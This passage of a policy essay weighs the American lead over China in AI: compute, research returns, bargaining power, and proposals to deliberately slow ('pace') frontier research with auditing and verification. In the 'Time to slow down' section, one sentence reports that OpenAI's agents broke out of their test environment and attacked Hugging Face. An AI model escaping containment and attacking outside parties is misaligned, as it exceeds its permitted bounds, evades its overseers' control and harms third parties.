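Parrack allows for this, estimating that a developer with 3.5 times a rival's compute does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the slower developer's methods improve fourfold a year, the faster developer's would improve about fourteenfold, and without leaks the gap between the two would widen by a factor of 3.5 every year.

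American developers have had several times as much compute as Chinese developers for years, yet the Chinese lag has not clearly widened since 2024. Perhaps AI was doing too little of the research until this summer for the extra compute to widen it. Or perhaps Chinese developers learned the American results fast enough to cancel the effect. The first explanation would favor a durable lead and the second would count against one, but the measurements so far fit either.

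Improvements may also get harder to find. Suppose that doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much work, it arrives in 1.5 times the time and progress slows. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, or less than about 1.4 times as much if research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but one year is a short horizon for a lead that is supposed to last. If returns fall quickly, the leader slows first because it reaches the hard problems first, and the follower narrows the gap.

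For some purposes, the follower does not need to narrow the gap. CNAS once estimated that the cost of training a model of any given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, which matches Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year. A government that wants a model able to monitor its citizens' messages, or to find flaws in old industrial software, can wait until such a model is cheap to train, and the model will be useful for that task even if American models are better. The gap matters more when the two sides' models work against each other, as when one attacks a network and the other defends it.

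China may be content with "good enough" in much of its economy. In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan writes that Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry are running several races at once, including in efficiency and adoption. By his figures, America's four biggest cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba has planned a little over $53 billion over three years. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Chan accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute, but he doubts that it does.

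### A lasting advantage

In *The Race to What?*, a criticism of Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" The question is fair to ask of nearly everyone who wants a longer lead, because they want it for different purposes.

In Anthropic's more hopeful scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, with China reaching their 2028 level only in 2029 or 2030. Whether that lead would last depends on what kind of race this is. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* distinguishes definite races, such as a marathon, from indefinite ones, and classes AI as indefinite because it has no clear endpoint. In an indefinite race, a country has to keep renewing its lead for as long as the rivalry lasts.

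AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that AI-driven research will go through a crucial period in 2027 and 2028, while SMIC is still trying to catch up. If that is right, the United States needs to stay ahead only until the period is over. Even a six-month lead could be enough, since very fast progress might achieve in that time what used to take years. But this depends on both the timing and the speed of the feedback, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times leaves plenty of room for the forecast to be wrong. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might take risks to prevent it.

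### Bargaining power

A lead can also give American negotiators leverage. Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. But the lead provides leverage only if China's leaders expect to still be behind when an agreement takes effect. If talks and preparations for inspection took a year and a half, a lag of six to eight months would give them good reason to stall.

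A large lead can also make a deal harder to reach. An agreement that slows both countries equally keeps China in second place, so Beijing has little reason to sign unless it fears uncontrolled AI for its own sake or gets something in return. Chips are the obvious thing to offer, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls".

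Some cooperation with China requires hardly any American lead. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the two countries' September dialogue, proposes that the United States and China find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Both governments benefit from that regardless of which is ahead. Since then, with a lead of well under a year, the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

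### Time to slow down

The use of the lead that attracted most attention in 2026 was "pacing", deliberately doing frontier research below full speed while continuing to sell and use existing models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to help make it possible. Over the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In September, Amodei took up the idea of pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He thought that developers would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they used "even an extra year or two" to make models safe before they became dangerously capable.

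The idea of using a lead to improve safety predates these proposals. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that every month of lead matters for safety because rivals in a tight race throw caution aside. But slowing down for safety uses up a lead quickly. If American developers go at half speed for a year and Chinese developers do not slow down, the Americans make six months' progress and lose six months of their lead. The lead lasts longer at three-quarters speed, but at any speed, the Americans can delay their progress only by the length of their initial lead before China draws level.

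Current estimates put the American lead at six to eight months. Slowing down for Amodei's "year or two" would use up all of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028, which the United States does not yet have. Leavy (2026) objects to the plan in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection is strong if the United States slows down alone, but weaker than these figures suggest, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American methods and model outputs to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too.

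Parrack thinks the United States can pace itself, because a developer with 3.5 times a rival's compute could match the rival's research speed with 29 per cent of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. He adds that going at full speed can itself cause delays, since safety failures have already forced OpenAI into pauses and a cancelled release that set it back weeks or months. His point about delays is persuasive, but his compute argument overlooks how much easier it is to follow than to lead. Chinese developers have kept pace for two years with a fraction of the compute, so they might gain on an American developer that cut its research down to their level.

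Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he proposes to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit would suit whoever is in front. That does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to have governments set the limits and outsiders check them. Amodei's November essay partly meets this need by proposing legislation with independent auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people.

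IFP's version of pacing is more modest. The government would name the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. If so, the scheme might use up little of the lead.

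Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that any American pause needs reciprocal Chinese restraint. If both countries slow down, the United States needs only enough of a lead to detect cheating and respond before China overtakes it, rather than a lead of a year or two. Suppose inspectors would take three months to discover a hidden training run and American developers would take another two to get back to full speed. Even if China gained a month on them in each of those five months, a lead of six to eight months would be enough, though not if detection took a year. IFP therefore wants Washington to pay for technology to verify what data centres are doing, and for ways of monitoring Chinese compute without Beijing's help.
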